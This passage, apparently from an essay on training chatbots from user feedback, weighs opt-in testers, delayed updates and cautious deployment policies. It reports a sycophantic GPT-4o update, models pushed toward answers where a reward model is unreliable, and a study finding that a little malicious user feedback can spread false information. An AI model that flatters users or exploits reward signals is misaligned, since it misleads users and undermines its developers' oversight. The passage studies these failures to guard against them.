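A developer could explore only with people who have agreed to it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to try some models before release. Using known testers may also protect against sabotage, since *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread false information to everyone. But volunteers may differ from other users. If 2% of people are susceptible to some form of manipulation, a random group of 100 testers has a 13% chance of including none of them, and the chance is higher if such people are less likely to volunteer. Consent is also less meaningful when testers would not notice the risk. The developer could contact them again once they have seen how the model's advice turned out.

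Developers can also delay updates. OpenAI needed about two days to recognise the GPT-4o problem, and in that time Cursor's system could complete nine or ten cycles. Nie and colleagues instead measured each new version of Meta's model for a week, usually with 10% of traffic, before judging it. However, waiting means training on older data. In one of their tests, a model trained on prompts from recent conversations achieved 10.6% more engagement per active user than one trained on prompts from earlier versions. Waiting also does not help with harms users never recognise.

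A third possibility is to explore elsewhere and give users only a cautious policy. Meta adopted a rough form of this caution after the twelfth version of its model failed. A reward model trained on conversations with users scored the new version's answers above the old one's 70.7% of the time, but a reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. After release, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy toward answers on which the reward model was unreliable. They now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and keep the win rate below 65%. Meta followed this rule for the next three versions, and engagement rose again.

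The limit on the win rate is closer to a KL penalty than to a lower confidence bound, since it restricts well-supported improvements as much as doubtful ones. It is also meant to protect engagement, and OpenAI's sycophantic update had done well on a similar measure. A true lower bound would not prevent sycophancy if the reward came only from users' ratings, because millions of ratings could leave almost no doubt that people like flattery.

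Caution toward users therefore works best when the reward comes from another source. Meta's main reward comes from trained annotators, partly because Nie and colleagues found users' reactions too easy to exploit. For example, people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when compliments are common. In some of this work, annotators read real conversations, filtered for privacy, and judge alternative final replies. A developer could show the annotators exploratory replies while giving the user the cautious one. As in decoupled approval, the reply being evaluated would then differ from the one that takes effect, at least for the user.

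This arrangement loses information that only the user has, such as whether the advice worked. It also requires users to accept that strangers may read their conversations. For a coding agent, much of the exploration could happen in a copy of the project, where a bad edit does no damage and automatic tests can check the result. Jackson and colleagues note that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.
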